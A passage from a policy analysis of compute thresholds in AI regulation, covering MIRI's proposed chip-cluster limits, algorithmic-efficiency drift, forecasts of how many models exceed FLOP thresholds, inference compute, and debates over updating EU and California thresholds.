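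The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate the world's AI chips and allow more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept together only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the thresholds are meant to prevent the training of superintelligence without covering most household and personal use.

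The agreement's limit on hardware supports its ban on large training runs, because an unmonitored cluster would take years to break the ban. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned. They could reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, in about 18 days, so the hardware limit does less to enforce the approval rule.

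The proposal also fixes some of the problems with a simple chip count. *Article II*, the definitions section of a related draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, measures clusters by total processing performance (TPP) and counts chips together if they are in the same place, share a fast enough connection or work on the same job. Five GB300s are over the limit, and a standard rack of 72 has 17 times the permitted TPP.

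Such a low limit would be very hard to enforce. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could fill about 1.26 million clusters of the maximum permitted size, and a group could try to hide a few dozen of them. By contrast, inspectors could in a few weeks visit every site in the world with the computing power of 200,000 GB300s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

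### Two drifts in opposite directions

A threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing, so they exceed the threshold by a widening margin.

Suppose a model with a certain capability takes 64,000 GB300s to train in 90 days. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model a year later takes about 21,000. Estimates of the actual rate vary:

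- Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for one level of image recognition had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, which is a 1.7-fold improvement a year.
- Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.
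- The 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain averages 2.5-fold a year.
- Epoch AI uses 3-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 6-fold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | GB300s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 38,000 | 22,000 |
| 2-fold | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 3-fold | 21,000 | 7,100 |
| 6-fold | 11,000 | 1,800 |

The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall more slowly for small developers, who gain less from the transformer because its advantage grows with scale. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret. But distillation can speed the decline by letting a small developer copy some of a large model's abilities without rediscovering how to train it.

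The second drift, growth in frontier training compute, raises the number of chips needed to match the frontier. If that compute grows fivefold in a year, the number rises from 64,000 GB300s to 320,000 for a 90-day run. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year since 2010, which would give 256,000 for the same run. With chips 1.6 times as fast, the fivefold case would need only about 200,000, and longer runs would reduce the number further.

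The two drifts call for opposite revisions. A government should divide its threshold by about three each year if it wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger, but multiply it by about five if it wants to cover only the leading developers. Starting from 200,000 GB300s, the threshold after two years would be about 22,000 for the first purpose and five million for the second, so no single number can serve both for long.

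The choice of unit also affects how quickly a fixed threshold loosens, though this effect is smaller. The next table shows how much more computing a fixed threshold permits after a year, and how much more useful training that represents if algorithms also improve threefold. The rates for chips and megawatts come from Pilz and colleagues' trends, and the rate for dollars comes from Epoch AI.

| Threshold fixed in | Computing permitted after one year | Including better algorithms |
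|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Dollars | 1.35 times | about 4 times |
| Megawatts | 1.25 times | about 3.8 times |
| FLOP/s or TPP | unchanged | 3 times |
| Training FLOP | unchanged | 3 times |

A chip count is the least stable of these units, because the same number of chips can train more capable models as chips get faster and algorithms improve. Stating the threshold in total processing performance (TPP) would correct for faster chips, but better algorithms account for more of the change, and they affect every measure of hardware or compute.

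Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would prohibit some research into better algorithms, because such research would allow more and more capable models to be trained within a fixed limit. The ban is consistent with their aim, but governments would have to police research as well as data centres, and research is much easier to hide.

### How many models will pass the fixed thresholds

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the second drift will affect regulators. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. The table gives their median forecast of the total number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% range in brackets.

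| Training compute | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast starts with all the computing used for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that 40% of this computing will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. The largest single run could take 5% to 50% of a year's total.

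The method's 90% ranges contained all the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023. This is only a modest test, because the method was built using data from the same years. The data also include only AI models that are notable in some way, so the medians are probably too low, especially for smaller models. On the other hand, some of the models will never be sold in Europe or the United States, so the laws there won't apply to them.

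The main effect on a regulator is that its workload grows every year. An office that could examine a handful of models in detail in 2024 would have over a hundred above the European threshold by 2028, many of them far behind the frontier. It would have to hire more staff, reduce the duties for less risky models or raise the threshold.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. A regulator could identify the largest training run to date and, for the next three months, apply the law to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were the record, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In their median forecast, the number of new models above this moving threshold stays at about 14 to 16 a year, although the range is 6 to 35.

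A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, which developers would have to report confidentially. As the threshold rose, the law would also stop covering some older models. Any that were dangerous when they were new would still be dangerous, unless people had since found defences against them.

### Systems that think longer

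Training thresholds don't count inference, the computing a model uses after its release. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews laws with such thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference. It suggests that a system which makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons at greater length, might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to do what would otherwise take 10^26. That hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured, and is ten times what Epoch AI estimated for the first reasoning techniques. But even a tenfold saving could move a model from just above a threshold to well below it.

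*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and that developers can reuse or distil existing models. Inference is also taking a larger share of total compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported training-to-inference ratio of about one to four, and warns that policymakers who ignore inference may underestimate a model's effect on the world.

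A chip count has an advantage here because, like the BIS limit on renting, it covers all the chips whatever they are doing. But a single user can still spend a lot of computing on one hard problem without reaching a hardware threshold. Suppose someone has DeepSeek's R1 make 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each. At two operations per active weight for each token, that takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the computing used to pretrain the model. One GB300 could do it in about ten hours at the speed Nvidia measured on short texts, though attempts this long would take longer.

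Running a trained AI system requires large numbers of chips only when many people use it or when one company runs thousands of copies. A hardware threshold therefore tracks the scale of a service reasonably well but is a poor guide to what its most determined user can do. Spreading the work over several sites also weakens any threshold that applies to each site separately.

### Thresholds as a first filter

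The AI researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should work as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should decide which precautions are necessary. The developer of a harmless model above the line would then have some paperwork to do, and the regulator could leave the model alone afterwards. They would allow precautions based on compute alone only if the regulator could lift them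 once they proved unnecessary. *Beyond Training* similarly calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" but says they do not cover the period after training.

This answer works well for harmless models above the threshold. It works less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody is required to test them. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate smaller models, but the Commission first has to learn that such a model is dangerous.

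The defence is also harder to apply to export rules, because a rough measure is easier to defend when a better measurement follows it. A licence requirement can work as a filter if officials examine each application and approve the harmless ones. Under the 2026 draft, however, crossing the 200,000-chip line would have led to talks about investment and security guarantees, neither of which would have shown whether the buyer's models were dangerous.

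Defenders also reply that governments can revise the numbers. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold was meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. The Institute for Law & AI argues that every threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. According to Kumar and Manning, the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold.

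California's procedure is slower. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. The legislature would still have to pass a new act to change the number. If that took a year, frontier training compute could grow another fivefold in the meantime.

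Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models above it are safe and the growing number of small developers who reach it as computing gets cheaper. The strength of society's defences also matters, since a model that can find security flaws is less dangerous once software companies have fixed them.

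The AI Diffusion Rule included a schedule that raised an approved company's limit eightfold in two years, so no repeated decisions were needed. That suited a trade rule whose limits were meant to stay behind the frontier. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, a safety rule with the same schedule would have allowed the equivalent of about 70 times as much training after two years.
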